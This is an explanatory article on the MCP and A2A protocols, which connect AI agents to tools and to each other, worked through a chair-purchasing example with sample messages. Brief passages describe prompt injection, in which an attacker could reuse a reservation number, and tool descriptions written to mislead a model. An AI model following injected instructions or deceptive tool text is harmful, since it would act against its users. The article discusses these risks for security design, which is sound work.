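# Protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, and how their interoperability is tested

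## Why do AI agents need shared protocols, and what does it mean for them to interoperate?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its next steps and acts by calling tools or sending messages. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query or a file edit. Companies build agents with different models and software, but these agents increasingly call the same tools and hand work to one another. Two open standards cover most of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets one agent find another, delegate a task to it and receive the result.

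The word "agent" is older than language models. In multi-agent systems research, it usually means an autonomous program that senses its surroundings, pursues objectives and communicates with other such programs. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as many developers now do, for a software component in which a language model carries out a multi-step task. Some agents follow a fixed script and consult the model at a few points, while others leave nearly every decision to it.

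### A purchase of 200 chairs

Suppose a company wants to buy 200 chairs. Its AI purchasing agent requests a quote from a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent has no stock figures of its own, so it queries the supplier's stock database, works out a price and sends the quote back.

A2A is meant for the exchange between the two companies' agents, and MCP for the one between the supplier's agent and the database. In each exchange, the program that sends a request is the client and the program that responds is the server. One program can have both roles. The supplier's agent is a server to the purchasing agent and a client to the database. In A2A, the agent that delegates is called the client agent, and the one that does the work is called the remote agent. In MCP, the program that offers the stock database to agents is called an MCP server.

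A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that pass between client and server. MCP's messages follow JSON-RPC, a small general-purpose format that the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) specified long before anyone built agents on language models, and A2A can use the same format. JSON is a way to write data as text, with names and values inside braces. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request that another program run one of its functions. Here is the stock check as a tool call, adapted from the examples in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and without the lines that identify the client and the protocol version:

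```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_stock",
    "arguments": { "item": "oak-chair" }
  }
}
```

The `method` is the operation the client wants, here a tool call. The `params` hold the tool's name and its inputs. The client picks the `id`, and the server must repeat it in the reply, so that a client with many open requests can match each answer to its question. The reply might be:

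```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "In stock: 240" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

### The arithmetic of integration

The supplier's developers could invent their own format to connect one agent to their own database without much work, and they wouldn't need a public standard. Custom connections become a burden when there are many agents and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says that every new data source needed its own custom implementation, which made connected systems hard to scale.

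If N applications each need to reach M tools, and every application connects in its own way, developers must write up to N × M connectors. With a common protocol, each application implements the client side once and each tool implements the server side once, for a total of N + M implementations. For 5 applications and 40 tools, that is 45 implementations instead of 200 connectors. Adding another tool requires one more implementation instead of five more connectors.

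The same integration problem grows faster when agents talk to each other, because any agent may need to reach any other. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 30 agents form 435 pairs, but a shared protocol needs only 30 implementations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services met this problem when they deployed multi-agent systems. To pass work between agents built on different frameworks, they had to write code for each particular pairing, and they had to start again with each new vendor. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way, and it gives no costs, but the complaint is a common one in software.

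The formula slightly overstates the benefit of standards. N × M is an upper limit, since few applications need every tool, and the count treats a ten-line connector and a full protocol implementation as equal. The saving, NM − (N + M), also depends on how many applications and tools adopt the standard. For a single application with 40 tools, the saving is negative, because 40 connectors are replaced by 41 implementations. The standard does shift most of that work to the tools' makers, but they will do it only if they expect other applications to connect as well. Rival standards also reduce the saving. If half of all tools follow one protocol and half another, every application that needs all of them has to implement both.

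The N + M count assumes that any two programs that implement the standard can work together. If pairs of programs still need private arrangements, developers again have to do separate work for each of those pairs.

### Three meanings of "interoperable"

People use "interoperable" to mean at least three different things, and evidence that two programs are interoperable in one sense is often weak evidence that they are in the others.

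At the most basic level, interoperability means that each side can read the structure of the messages the other sends. JSON-RPC reserves error codes for failures at this level: −32700 if the text is not valid JSON, −32600 if it is valid JSON but not a valid request, and −32601 if the requested method does not exist. An ordinary program can check all of this without a language model or any knowledge of the subject of the messages.

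Shared meaning also requires both sides to interpret a message the same way. The reply "In stock: 240" can be valid JSON and still be misread. Suppose the database counts every chair in the warehouse, including 90 that the supplier has sold but not yet shipped. The supplier's agent takes 240 as the number it can sell and quotes for 200 chairs when only 150 are free, a mistake that no error code covers.

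Protocols can narrow this gap but not close it. An MCP server may publish an output schema, a formal description of the fields in a tool's results, and the client can validate each result against it. In one Model Context Protocol example, a weather tool's schema requires a number named "temperature", but the unit, Celsius, appears only in a free-text description. A server that returned 72 in Fahrenheit would therefore pass validation. MCP also has a separate kind of error for requests that are well formed but contain invalid values, such as a departure date in the past. The client should pass these errors on to the model so that it can correct itself, which helps with misunderstandings the tool's developer foresaw.

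Joint success means that the work people wanted gets done. Suppose every message parses, the stock figure is right, and both agents interpret the quote the same way, as 200 chairs at an agreed price, delivered in nine weeks. The purchase is still useless if the company needs the chairs in three weeks and its purchasing agent never mentioned the deadline.

The distinction between the last two is old. The lecture slides *Agent Communication Languages*, which predate the present wave of agents, divide understanding a common language into knowing what its words mean and knowing how to use them to perform tasks and achieve goals.

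Success at one of the three does not guarantee success at the others. An agent can recover from a malformed request by trying again, and a misread stock figure does no harm if the buyer settles for 100 chairs. So a high rate of finished tasks does not prove that the agents understood each other, and a perfect score for well-formed messages is only weak evidence that the chairs will arrive. The three also need different tests. A checker can compare messages with the written specification, but testing joint success requires giving the agents a job and looking at the result.

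### Earlier languages for agents

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise the meaning of messages between agents. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came from the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, followed with its own Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL. Both languages gave every message a type that showed what the sender was doing, such as asking, telling or requesting. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIPA also standardised the platform around the messages, with a directory for finding agents, a service for managing them, a transport service and a set of fixed interaction patterns. FIPA's library of message types became a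 standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002).

Each message type got its meaning from what agents believe and want. In the lecture slides of Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), an agent can properly make a request if it believes that the receiver can do the task, that the receiver believes this too, and that it wants the task done itself. Afterwards, the receiver should believe that the sender believes it wants the task done. In the chair example, the supplier's agent would have to know what the purchasing agent believes about the supplier, but it sees only the message. Nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs, so nobody can tell whether it is using the language correctly. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that agents in most applications are autonomous and differently built, with no uniform way to determine their beliefs and intentions. Singh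 (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, also observed that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not communicate, although such languages had been in use for years. In course slides for *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2018), he later added that one standard meaning per message type was rarely adequate, so developers added further meanings without documenting them.

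Singh proposed defining messages by their public consequences instead. Under this definition, a supplier that quotes a price for 200 chairs commits to that price, and either side can check the record of messages to see whether the supplier kept to it. Predoaia and colleagues report that many later approaches also defined messages this way, which works regardless of how the agents are designed internally.

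Petrova and colleagues put less weight on hidden beliefs in explaining FIPA's trouble than on its complexity and its poor fit with the web, where servers handle simple requests that do not depend on a long shared conversation. They also argue that the agents of the time were not capable enough to make the effort worthwhile. Their most telling example for interoperability is Agentcities, an experiment in which agents that complied with the standards could parse each other's messages and shared a formal vocabulary, but still needed extra agreements, made outside the protocol, before they could work together. This brought back the work of making separate arrangements for each pair of agents.

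MCP and A2A rely on a language model to read descriptions of tools and agents written in ordinary language, and do not try to define what an agent means by a message. Petrova and colleagues describe this as moving meaning into the model from the platform or the data, where earlier generations had placed it. This avoids the work of agreeing on a formal vocabulary, but it also means the specifications can do little to ensure that meaning is shared. The Model Context Protocol overview limits the standard to the exchange of context and leaves each application to decide how to use the model. A2A goes further with its principle of opaque execution, under which agents cooperate without seeing each other's model, tools, memory or plans. FIPA's designers needed access to an agent's beliefs and could not get it, whereas A2A's designers have given up on access and rely on two separate models interpreting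 the same text in the same way.

### How the standards developed

Both standards began inside one company and now sit in the same foundation.

- On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released MCP as an open standard, with ready-made servers for systems such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.
- On 9 April 2025 Google launched A2A. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, listed more than 50 partner companies and presented it as a complement to MCP.
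- On 23 June 2025 A2A moved to the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, with the stated aim of keeping it neutral between vendors.
- On 29 August 2025 IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a rival that had appeared a month before A2A, merged into it. Blair and Segal (2025), in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, announced that its team would wind down active development and contribute to A2A.
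- On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and Anthropic donated MCP to it. By then developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).
- In March 2026 the A2A project released version 1.0, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes as the first stable version.
- On 28 July 2026 MCP received its fifth specification release. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session, so that each request now carries what the server needs to answer it.
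- On 17 August 2026 the AAIF announced that A2A was joining, a move also covered in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), which announced the project's acceptance into the AAIF, is dated 27 August 2026. Some papers wrongly date this step to 2025, an easy mistake because A2A joined the Linux Foundation in June of that year and the Linux Foundation created the AAIF in December. A2A was not among the AAIF's founding projects, which were MCP, the agent framework goose and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) still listed the Linux Foundation itself as A2A's host.

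## How does the Model Context Protocol connect an agent to a tool?

The July 2026 revision changed the form of every request and result in MCP but kept the same three participants. The host is the application that runs the agent. In the chair example, it is the supplier's quoting software. Each client inside the host connects to one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients. A server can be a program on the same machine that exchanges text with the host through standard input and output (a transport called stdio). It can also be a remote service, like the supplier's stock server, that the client reaches over HTTP.

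This arrangement is meant to isolate servers from each other. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as design principles that the full conversation stays with the host and that no server can see into another. The host has to enforce this, and a model can still copy the buyer's name into a stock query that doesn't need it.

Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are data to read, and prompts, which are reusable templates for instructing a model. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of a database server with tools that run queries, a resource that contains the database's schema and a prompt with a few sample queries. Tools carry most of the risk because a model can call them on its own initiative and they can change things as well as read them.

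### The stock check, message by message

Before anything else, the supplier's client may find out what the stock server supports:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "server/discover",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "quote-agent", "version": "1.0" }
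    }
  }
}
```

The server replies with its protocol versions and the kinds of things it offers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
    "capabilities": { "tools": {} },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": { "name": "warehouse", "version": "3.2" }
    },
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
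  }
}
```

Every server must support this request, but a client can skip it because every later request also carries the `_meta` block. The block must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Here the client declares that it can ask the user questions, which MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires servers to reject a request that lacks either entry. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol release announcement lacks both, so a developer who copies it will get an error from any server that follows the specification. The client's and server's names are optional and the protocol does not verify them, so neither side should base a security decision on them.

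Next, the client requests the list of tools (without the `_meta` block, for brevity):

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/list", "params": {} }
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "check_stock",
        "description": "Count the units of an item in the warehouse",
        "inputSchema": {
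          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "item": { "type": "string", "description": "Product code" }
          },
          "required": ["item"]
        },
        "outputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "in_stock": { "type": "integer" } },
          "required": ["in_stock"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
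  }
}
```

The input schema formally describes the tool's arguments, in this case one required piece of text called `item`, so software can check a call against it. The host puts the definitions from all its servers into the model's context, alongside the request for 200 chairs, and the model picks the tool whose description, written in ordinary prose, seems to fit. Microsoft's *MCP best practices* advises developers not to hardcode tool names or parameters, because the set of tools can change.

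The description above is accurate, but it doesn't make clear whether sold chairs count. The developer could add "including units already sold but not yet shipped".

Once the model has chosen `check_stock` and filled in the product code, the client sends the call. Over HTTP the whole request looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
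MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: check_stock

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_stock",
    "arguments": { "item": "oak-chair" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "quote-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
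    }
  }
}
```

The result contains the figure twice, once as text and once as structured data that follows the output schema:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "{\"in_stock\": 240}" }],
    "structuredContent": { "in_stock": 240 }
  }
}
```

The host passes this to the model, which works out a price and writes the quote.

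### Why the maintainers removed sessions

Suppose the supplier runs three copies of its stock server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests among them. Before July 2026, a client first sent an `initialize` request, and the copy that received it returned a session ID. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) explains that every later request had to carry that ID, which tied the client to that copy. The other copies would have no record of the session, so the supplier's engineers had to make the load balancer send each client back to the same copy or give all three copies a shared store of sessions.

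Without sessions, the load balancer can simply take the copies in turn.

| In the supplier's deployment | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| First message | `initialize` | Any request |
| Later requests | Need the original copy or a shared session store | Can go to any copy |
| Limiting calls to one tool | Gateway parses the JSON body | Gateway reads the `Mcp-Name` header |
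| Asking the user something | Server sends a request while the call stays open | Server returns a question, and the client repeats the call |
| Reply stream breaks | Client may be able to resume it | Client sends a new request |

The new headers are for gateways, the programs a company uses to route and police its traffic. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to allow at most ten database queries per customer per minute, and none from test machines in a certain region. Enforcing such rules used to require parsing the body of every message, so in most cases he had seen, nobody wrote them. Now the tool's name is in a header, and a server can mark arguments such as the region for copying into headers too. A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it. Older versions of the protocol lack this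 check, so Körbächer recommends that gateways verify the protocol version before using the headers.

The two cache fields in the tool list above let a client reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and "public" lets a shared gateway serve the same copy to everyone. A supplier that shows different tools to different customers must mark its lists "private", or one customer may receive another's list. The official Python toolkit defaults to "private" and a lifetime of zero, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. These defaults are safe, but clients gain nothing from caching until a developer changes them.

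Some tools still need to keep track of earlier calls. If the supplier's agent reserves 200 chairs and later releases them, the server can return a reservation number from the first call and require it as an argument in the second. The maintainers report that this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the number and pass it from one tool to another. But the model can also lose or mistype the number, and Körbächer warns that an attacker could read and reuse it through prompt injection, which is text in outside content that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. The server should therefore check on every call that the caller has a right to that reservation.

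The loss of resumable streams can also lead to duplicate actions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client to send a request again, under a new ID, if the reply stream breaks. Repeating a stock check is harmless, but if the connection fails just after the server reserves 200 chairs, the second request could reserve another 200 unless the server's developer has planned for repeats.

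The revision also divided MCP users between two kinds of version. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls those with a handshake "legacy" and the newer ones "modern". If a server receives a request that uses a modern version it doesn't support, it returns a list of the versions it does support, and the client can try again with one they share. If they share none, they can't work together, even though both implement MCP. Thousands of servers predate the change, so many clients will probably have to support both kinds for some years.

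### Asking the user something during a call

Suppose the stock server requires a sales manager's approval for large reservations. Previously it could send the question as a request of its own while the original call stayed open, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes. An open call again tied the client to one copy of the server. Under the replacement, Multi Round-Trip Requests, the server ends the call by returning a question:

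```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "approval": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Reserve 200 oak chairs for 14 days?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
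            "required": ["approved"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "kX92bQ..."
  }
}
```

The host shows the manager a form, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "reserve_stock",
    "arguments": { "item": "oak-chair", "quantity": 200 },
    "inputResponses": {
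      "approval": { "action": "accept", "content": { "approved": true } }
    },
    "requestState": "kX92bQ..."
  }
}
```

The `requestState` string holds whatever the server needs to resume the request. The client must return it unchanged, and any of the three copies of the server can then finish the job. Because the string passes through the client, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat it as something an attacker may have altered. If tampering could do real harm, the server must protect the string cryptographically, for instance with a signature. The server should also include the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the string. But a client could still submit the same valid string twice before it expires. A server that must honour each approval only once has to keep its own record, so its copies need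 shared storage again in that case.

Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the release announcement that Supabase's server already ran without sessions and so could not easily ask users questions. With the new mechanism, it can request confirmation before running a query that would delete data. However, the specification lets clients gather input "from the user or other sources", so the server cannot distinguish a manager's approval from one filled in by the agent's own software.

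### Extensions and deprecated features

Two optional extensions cover work that doesn't fit a single request and reply. The Tasks extension is for slow jobs, such as a full recount of the warehouse. A client declares in its request that it supports the extension, and the server may then return a handle instead of a result. The client checks progress with `tasks/get`, sends more input with `tasks/update` and requests cancellation with `tasks/cancel`, which does not always take effect, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. An experimental version was part of the core protocol in November 2025, before MCP had a formal way to add extensions. The second extension, MCP Apps, lets a server show charts, forms or video players inside a conversation, according to the Model Context Protocol list of extensions. The supplier could use it to show a buyer a delivery calendar instead of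 a paragraph of dates.

The maintainers also deprecated three older features. Roots lets a client tell a server which folders it should work in, and developers should now pass folders as ordinary arguments. Logging sends a server's diagnostic messages to the client, which general-purpose logging tools can do instead. Sampling lets a server use the host's language model, so the server's developer doesn't have to choose or pay for one. Servers that need a model should now call a provider directly, which moves the cost to whoever runs the server. All three features still work, and under the normal policy the maintainers can't remove any of them before July 2027.

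### Authorisation

A remote stock server should not answer just anyone. MCP uses OAuth, the web standard behind buttons that let one service use your account on another without learning your password. In the terms of Model Context Protocol (2025), the MCP server holds the protected data, the MCP client seeks access on someone's behalf, and an authorisation server deals with the user and issues access tokens. For the supplier, a first connection could go as follows:

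1. The client calls the stock server without a token. The server refuses and points to a file that names its authorisation server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server with a web address, where it has published a description of itself. The older method, in which each client registered separately with each authorisation server, still works, but the maintainers have deprecated it.
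3. An employee logs in and approves the access. The authorisation server sends the client a short-lived code.
4. If the reply names its issuer, the client checks that this is the server it contacted. It then exchanges the code for a token that is valid only for the stock server.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the stock server checks each time that the token was meant for it.

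The check in step 4 protects clients that use several authorisation servers, since an attacker might otherwise trick a client into sending a code to the wrong place. The check in step 5 prevents a dishonest server from reusing a token elsewhere. Checking with the authorisation server on every request can be slow, so Körbächer suggests storing the result for a short time. If the stock server stores it for 60 seconds, a token may keep working for up to a minute after the company revokes it.

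The specification recommends these rules for HTTP but doesn't require them. A local server instead takes its credentials from the machine it runs on. The token shows what a client may access, but not whether the agent is using that access for the purpose the employee intended.

### The cost of many tools

A model can only choose a tool whose definition it has seen, so the obvious design puts every definition into its context at the start. The definitions from one stock server take up little space, but those from dozens of servers can take up more than the job itself. Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* compares about 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for loading every definition with about 2,000 for loading only those a job needs. It presents these figures as an illustration and describes no experiment behind them. If a model had room for 200,000 tokens, loading every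 definition would fill three quarters of its context before it had read the buyer's request.

The recommended remedy is for the host to withhold the full list from the model and provide a search tool instead. The model searches for "stock", gets a few names with short descriptions, loads the definition of `check_stock` and calls it. The documentation suggests switching to this method once definitions take up between 1% and 5% of the context. Below that, the extra search only adds delay. The search can also miss the right tool, which can't happen when all the definitions are already loaded. This method can also cost more, because AI providers charge less for unchanged text that a model has processed recently, and inserting new definitions in the middle of a conversation can cancel the discount on everything after them.

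The streaming service Prime Video instead had its server reveal tools by category. According to an Agentic AI Foundation article, this depended on the session ID and on clients correctly handling notices of a changed tool list, which Prime Video could guarantee only because it built the clients itself. The July revision removed the session ID and forbids a server from varying its tool list as a side effect of earlier requests, so Prime Video's design would have to change to work under it.

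Tool results fill the context as well. If the supplier's agent has to find every product with fewer than 50 units left, direct tool calls would send hundreds of stock figures through the model. Instead, the model can write a short program:

```python
low = []
for item in product_codes:
    if check_stock(item)["in_stock"] < 50:
        low.append(item)
print(low)
```

The host runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access. Whenever the program calls `check_stock`, the host intercepts the call, sends an ordinary `tools/call` request to the stock server and returns the result to the program. Only the final list reaches the model. In the documentation's error-log example, this replaces more than 100,000 tokens of results with a script of about 200 tokens and a summary of about 15.

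Output schemas matter more here because the program above needs a field called `in_stock` with a number in it, while a model can usually make sense of "In stock: 240". A model that read each result might also notice a product with −5 units, whereas the program would add it to the list. A user who approves a program has not approved every call it makes, so the documentation requires the host to check each call against what the user allowed. If a program fails halfway through a series of reservations, some chairs are already set aside, and the model has to report that.

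### What MCP leaves undefined

A tool's description is its developer's claim about what the tool does, and a dishonest developer can write one to mislead the model. A client can confirm that `check_stock` accepts text and returns an integer, but no MCP message shows that the integer came from the stock database. A server that returned 240 for every product would conform to the specification, and so would one that also placed an order each time, or one that passed the question to another agent. Definitions may include annotations about a tool's behaviour, but the MCP specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification does not define how a client should decide which servers to trust.

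Human oversight is also largely up to the host. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that hosts show users a call's inputs before sending it. Neither is required, so the supplier could let its agent reserve chairs without human supervision and still comply with MCP.

The protocol also doesn't require a tool result to show how old its data is, though a server may attach a modification time. The cache lifetime in the example applies to the list of tools, not to the result. If the warehouse updates its database only at night, a figure of 240 at four in the afternoon may leave out that day's sales.

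## How does Agent2Agent let one agent delegate work to another?

The supplier's agent can look up which tools its stock server offers. But under A2A's principle of opaque execution, the purchasing agent at the other company can't see how the supplier's agent works internally, or even tell whether a stock database exists.

A2A therefore standardises only what passes between the two. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects and treats everything else as transport detail:

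- An Agent Card is a JSON file in which the remote agent states its name, skills, addresses and login requirements.
- A message is one turn in the conversation. It consists of parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.
- A task is a tracked unit of work with an identifier and a state.
- An artifact is what a task produces, such as a document or a data record.

### From request to quote

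The purchasing agent first needs the supplier's card. If it knows the supplier's web domain, it can try a fixed path, here `https://supplier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A short card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Furniture Quotes",
  "description": "Quotes prices and delivery dates for office furniture",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/grpc",
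      "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    },
    {
      "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
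  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "bulk-quote",
      "name": "Bulk quotes",
      "description": "Quotes for large orders of chairs and desks",
      "tags": ["furniture", "quotes"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The supplier lists its addresses under `supportedInterfaces` in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. This purchasing agent supports JSON-RPC but not gRPC, so it uses the second address. The card also requires a bearer token, a secret string that the company must already have obtained from the supplier. Some agents provide a longer card after login, which may list skills that only registered customers can use.

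An MCP tool comes with a schema for its inputs, but an A2A skill has only a description, tags, sample prompts and a list of accepted formats. The purchasing agent can't learn from the card which details the supplier needs for a quote, so it just asks:

```http
POST /rpc HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.supplier.example
Content-Type: application/json
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbG...
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
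  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-1",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [{ "text": "Please quote for 200 oak chairs." }]
    }
  }
}
```

Every message from the client has the role `ROLE_USER`, even when a program wrote it. The supplier's agent creates a task and finds that it needs a delivery date:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
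  "result": {
    "task": {
      "id": "task-58",
      "contextId": "ctx-12",
      "status": {
        "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
        "message": {
          "messageId": "msg-2",
          "contextId": "ctx-12",
          "taskId": "task-58",
          "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
          "parts": [{ "text": "By what date do you need them?" }]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The purchasing agent can answer from its instructions or ask an employee. Either way, it sends a second message with the task's ID:

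```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-3",
      "taskId": "task-58",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [{ "text": "By 15 January 2027." }]
    }
  }
}
```

The supplier's agent now queries its stock server over MCP and works out a price. The purchasing agent sees none of this and receives only the finished task, with the quote as an artifact:

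```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "task": {
      "id": "task-58",
      "contextId": "ctx-12",
      "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
      "artifacts": [
        {
          "artifactId": "quote-1",
          "name": "Chair quote",
          "parts": [
            {
              "data": {
                "item": "oak-chair",
                "quantity": 200,
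                "unitPrice": 85,
                "currency": "EUR",
                "deliveryDate": "2027-01-12"
              },
              "mediaType": "application/json"
            }
          ]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

By asking its question, the supplier's agent prevented the failure described earlier, in which the purchasing agent never mentioned its deadline. A2A gave the supplier's agent a way to ask, but whether it asks depends on its model and developer.

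The remote agent may also reply with a plain message without creating a task. *Life of a Task*, a guide to A2A, suggests this for simple exchanges, such as asking whether the supplier sells oak chairs. The guide leaves the choice to the remote agent, so a client has to be ready for both kinds of reply.

Suppose the company then decides that it needs only 180 chairs. A finished task can't restart, so the purchasing agent sends a new message in the same context and refers to the old task:

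```json
{
  "messageId": "msg-4",
  "contextId": "ctx-12",
  "referenceTaskIds": ["task-58"],
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [{ "text": "Please requote for 180 chairs." }]
}
```

The supplier's agent answers with a second task and a second quote. Each quote is easy to trace to one request, but A2A does not record that the second replaces the first. The guide recommends that the remote agent reuse the artifact's name and leaves the client to track which version is current.

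### The states of a task

Each state's full name starts with `TASK_STATE_`.

| State | Kind | In the chair example |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | Active | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the request |
| `WORKING` | Active | It is checking stock and working out a price |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | Interrupted | It needs a delivery date |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | Interrupted | It needs a credential or someone's approval |
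| `COMPLETED` | Terminal | The quote is ready |
| `FAILED` | Terminal | The stock database is down and the agent has given up |
| `CANCELED` | Terminal | The purchasing agent has withdrawn the request |
| `REJECTED` | Terminal | The supplier's agent declines to quote |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | Placeholder | The state is unknown |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines these states but has no complete table of the moves between them. The usual path is:

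```text
SUBMITTED --> WORKING --> COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED
               ^   |
               |   v
      INPUT_REQUIRED or AUTH_REQUIRED
```

A task can also end early. The supplier's agent may reject a request as soon as it arrives, or the purchasing agent may ask to cancel the task while a question is still open. The supplier's agent may be unable to carry out the cancellation.

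A task cannot leave a terminal state. The purchasing agent gets an `UnsupportedOperationError` if it sends another message to the finished task, and a `TaskNotCancelableError` if it tries to cancel it. The remote agent returns the same `TaskNotFoundError` for an ID that doesn't exist and for the ID of another customer's task, so a competitor can't guess IDs to find out who else is buying chairs. The remote agent must also reject a message that pairs a task's ID with the wrong context ID.

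Handling `AUTH_REQUIRED` is more complicated than answering a question about dates, because the answer may be a secret. Suppose the supplier's agent delegates the delivery to a haulier's agent, which needs a manager's approval to book a lorry. The haulier's agent moves its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`. The supplier's agent can then do the same with its own task, so the request passes back along the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can approve it.

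By default, the credential goes directly to the agent that asked for it, over a secure channel outside A2A. The haulier's agent may then resume work without telling the supplier's agent, so the supplier's agent has to keep monitoring the task. If the agents instead agree to pass credentials inside messages, every agent in the chain handles them. In that case, the specification recommends encrypting a sensitive credential and tying it to the agent that asked, so that the others can't read or use it.

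### Following a slow task

By default, a `SendMessage` call stays open until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. Ghumare considers this reasonable for a five-second answer but not for a twenty-minute research job, and says it is the most likely reason an agent's calls time out at a gateway. A client can instead set `returnImmediately` to true and follow the task separately.

The specification contradicts itself on this default. Its description of `SendMessage` requires an immediate reply, but its description of the field requires the agent to wait. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* and Ghumare both support the second reading. A client that sets the field to true gets an immediate reply under either reading.

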